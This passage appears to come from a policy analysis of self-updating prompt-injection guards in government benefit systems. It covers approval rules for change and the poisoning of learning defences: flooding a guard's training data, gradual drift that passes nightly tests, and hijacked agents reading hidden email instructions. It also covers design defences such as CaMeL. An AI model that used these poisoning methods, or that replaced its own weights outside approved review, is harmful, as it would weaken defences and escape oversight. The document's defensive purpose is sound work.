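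An agency could easily miss the problem if it checked only the overall false positive rate. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 1% of harmless claims and the agency tests each update on 1,000 of them. If three of these are corrected claims, which ask the agency to disregard an earlier form, blocking all three raises the rate to about 1.3%, within the normal variation for a sample that size. The agency would need to test each kind of claim separately. If it tried 60 corrected claims and the agent blocked none, it could be fairly confident that the true false positive rate for such claims was below 5%.

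CM-3 requires whoever approves a change to consider the security and privacy analysis first. For classes C and D, the body that oversees changes also includes security and privacy representatives.

**Restoring an earlier agent.** With the old weights saved, staff could restore Monday's agent in minutes. They would still have to find and process the claims the newer agent had blocked. They would also have to correct Tuesday's training data, or the agent would learn the same mistake the next night. Monday's agent would still be weak against the attacks the reviewers had just confirmed, so staff would need a temporary rule for those.

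A class B service would have to analyse the update and limit who can make it, but its baseline does not require formal approval under CM-3 or a stored copy of an earlier version.

### When a supplier runs the gateway

Many agencies would rent the gateway as a cloud service. Cloud providers used to need permission before making a significant change to a service with federal customers. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could notify agencies instead, partly so that government would get improvements without long delays. The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). They start to apply to services that are already certified on 1 January 2027, with a grace period, but providers can adopt them earlier.

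| Type of change | Notice to agencies | Relevant example in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Updating a security product's threat signatures |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | Initial plan at least 30 business days before, final plan at least 10 before, then further notices afterwards | Adding an AI capability that trains on federal customer data |

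A supplier that wanted the gateway to start learning from claims would therefore have to give about six weeks' notice. The rules do not specify how to classify the nightly updates that follow. The supplier could call them routine, since routine changes are often automatic and new weights do a similar job to new threat signatures. But a routine change should have no major effect on the service's availability, and 300 people a day have just lost access.

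If the supplier classified Tuesday's update as adaptive, it could wait 10 business days before telling the agency. By then the agent would have blocked about 3,000 corrected claims. The notice would have to explain the effect on customers and give the name and title of the person who approved the change. When an agent replaces its own weights, no one has approved the change unless the supplier makes an employee responsible for each version.

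The agency carries the risk in the meantime. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, from the pilot of this process, states that agencies' authorising officials should account for the possibility that a provider will change its service. An official worried about overnight learning would have to address it in the contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to freeze the weights between agreed releases.

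Federal technology staff at one roundtable thought the gap was wider. ATARC's *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency* reports their view that FedRAMP gives useful baseline assurance but was not designed to evaluate how AI systems behave or where their training data came from. The notification rules also do not specifically require a supplier to test which harmless requests a new version blocks.

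### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on guidance that could settle some of these questions. An *overlay* adapts the general SP 800-53 controls to a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) proposes five overlays, which cover language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The components to be covered include model weights, so an overlay could state when new weights need approval.

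NIST has been slow to produce the overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and then aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an outline of the overlay for predictive systems, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by mid-February. The project's page still listed no public draft of any overlay on 20 October 2026, after that fiscal year had ended.

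The update that day concerned the project's name. An order of 29 September directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the new term covers the same systems and that older documents remain valid, so the change doesn't affect the controls. Until the overlays appear, a supplier or researcher can map a defence to the existing controls, as Patil does for CivicShield. Each agency still has to decide how those controls apply to model weights.

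### Stricter terms for national security

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires more than notification. It tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system their people depend on for their missions. The same clause covers disabling or degrading the system.

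The memorandum binds the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. An agency that only pays disability benefits would normally fall outside it, as would state and county offices. Suppliers come under it indirectly, through their contracts. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

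The definitions do not include "materially". A supplier could argue that an update was immaterial if it moved a few borderline scores, but would struggle to do so if it changed decisions for a whole class of users. The clause is also aimed at outsiders, so it would cover a supplier that retrained a gateway on its own servers and installed the result overnight. It may not cover a gateway that the Department of War hosted and trained itself, because no company would be making the change. The memorandum would still require that gateway to be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

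More detailed rules should follow. The memorandum, which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave officials 90 days (until 3 September) to write a policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days (until 3 October) to prepare baseline security practices and standard test methods. None of the three documents appears to be public yet, although some of the material may be classified. The Committee on National Security Systems, which shares responsibility for the policy, is being rebuilt under a separate memorandum (ExecutiveGov, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

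In the same year, the government stopped requiring advance approval for most changes to civilian cloud services and began requiring it for material changes to national security AI. A supplier that sold one learning gateway to both markets would probably have to offer two versions or put every customer on the slower schedule.

### What an attacker can do to a learning defence

The delay has a security purpose. An attacker who can send messages to a learning defence can also influence its training.

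The clearest experiment on this dates from 2008, when Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. They could make it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The attack messages were spam full of ordinary words, so when the filter learned them as spam, it began to reject ordinary mail as well. The disability agency's gateway made the same kind of mistake on Tuesday night, and an attacker could have caused it deliberately. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a learning guard for a language model, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

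The attack needs no false labels. An attacker can also make it work in the other direction by sending many harmless messages that look slightly suspicious. Honest reviewers correctly mark them as harmless, and the guard gradually learns to tolerate more suspicious text.

Small changes can get through nightly tests even when their total effect is large. Suppose the agency accepts an update if the share of known attacks the guard catches drops by no more than one percentage point from the previous night. A guard that starts at 95% could fall to 75% in 20 nights and pass every test. If the agency instead compared each update with the last version people approved, it would reject anything below 94%.

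Training a guard on this week's attacks can also weaken its response to last year's, because a neural network uses the same weights for both. In the pilot for RETA, training on a narrow set of attacks left the model slightly more vulnerable to a different family. The pilot included only one round of training, and repeated updates could do more or less damage.

Attackers could push old attacks out of the training data sooner by sending many new messages. Suppose the gateway trains on its latest 10,000 examples and gains 500 a day. An old attack then drops out after 20 days. If an attacker adds 1,500 messages a day and they all enter the data, the old attack drops out after five. The agency can prevent this by keeping a permanent collection of past attacks and using it both in training and in the test that every new version has to pass. It should also limit how many examples come from any one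 source, as Uber does when it revises its lists of permitted requests.

### Overnight learning or scheduled releases

An agency that retrained its gateway every week could do all of this before the new version made any decisions. Staff would check the week's labels, train a candidate, and test it on the permanent collection and on each kind of harmless claim. The candidate could then go through a staged release like the one Uber uses for its lists, while staff examined the cases it decided differently from the live version.

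If updates are released weekly and testing and approval take three days, the fix for an attack discovered at a random point in the week will take six and a half days on average, and ten at worst. A defence that learned overnight would respond within a day, if somebody had noticed the attack and labelled it correctly.

But the agency can change safeguards outside the model the same day, for example by withdrawing a tool from the assistant. FedRAMP lets providers make even transformative changes during an incident and complete the notices and assessment afterwards. Such emergency measures are usually easier to understand and undo than new weights, which weakens the case for letting the agent update itself.

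CM-3 lets the agency define which types of change it controls, so a compromise is possible. The agency could approve a narrow range of overnight updates in advance, such as those that can send more requests to reviewers but can't block anything new. Under that limit, Tuesday's update would have sent 300 corrected claims to staff. At two minutes each, that is 10 hours of extra work, but nobody would have gone without a benefit. An attacker could still try to overload the reviewers, so the approved range would also need a cap on referrals.

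Scheduled releases look like the better choice for most agencies. Overnight learning only speeds up the response to attacks that someone has already found by a few days, and the emergency measures provide part of that benefit. Overnight learning would be easier to justify for a service that faced new attacks every day and had enough staff to label them.

### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

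British advice gives learned detectors a smaller part in the defence. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 publication *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no firm boundary between commands and data. A confusable deputy is a system that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

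His main advice is to put most of the design effort into safeguards outside the model that limit its actions, and less into keeping hostile text away from it. He recommends a rule, from a discussion between two developers, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. In the county benefits office, an assistant that had just opened a claimant's email could then look up only that claimant's records.

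David C includes detection among current research approaches and accepts that marking untrusted text can make attacks harder. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always find new wording, and of products whose makers claim to stop prompt injection. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several attempts and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

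The Center for Internet Security similarly advises American state and local governments to prioritise limited access and human approval over training the model. EchoLeak supports both organisations' advice, because Copilot could still open internal files after its classifier missed the email.

CaMeL takes this approach furthest. David C cites the paper, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design. It divides the work as follows:

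1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks fixed rules before every tool call.

For the late-payment email, the program might extract a claim number, look up the payment and draft a reply to the sender. The hidden paragraph can't add a step that searches for another claimant, but it might corrupt the extraction so that the second model returns the other claimant's number. If somebody had written a rule that the record must belong to the sender, it would stop the lookup.

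Separating control from data makes an agent less useful. In the developers' own test on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The loss could well be greater in an office, where the next step often depends on what a message contains. Wang and colleagues warn that this separation can severely reduce usefulness on complex tasks.

This is the best argument for using both kinds of defence. The office could run predictable jobs, such as answering questions about payments, under a fixed plan. Jobs that depend on the content of a message would go to a more flexible agent with narrower access and a learned guard. A caseworker would have to approve anything before the agent sent it. Attackers would target the flexible agent, so its guard would face most of the serious attacks, but the agent's narrower access means a successful attack would expose much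 less.

Fixed limits won't detect a forged medical letter that leads to the wrong payment through permitted steps, or a caseworker who looks up a former partner for a reason that sounds legitimate. A learned guard might recognise some of these cases. With the limits in place, its errors would also do less harm, because an injection it missed still couldn't open every claimant's file. With that protection, the office could take a week to test each new version before using it.
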